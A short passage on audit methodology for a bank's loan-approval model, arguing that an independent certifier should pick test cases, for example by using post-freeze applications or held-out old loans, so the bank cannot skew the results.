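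The certifier should also choose the test cases. A bank that supplies them could leave out difficult applicants, perhaps by labelling their records as errors. For the attack test and the approval gap, the certifier can use applications that arrive after the model is frozen, which the bank can't have used in training. Calibration takes longer to test this way because the certifier has to wait to see which borrowers default. The practical alternative is to set aside a random sample of old loans before training begins, but the bank will usually still have copies, so the certifier would have to inspect the training records to check that the bank kept those loans out.
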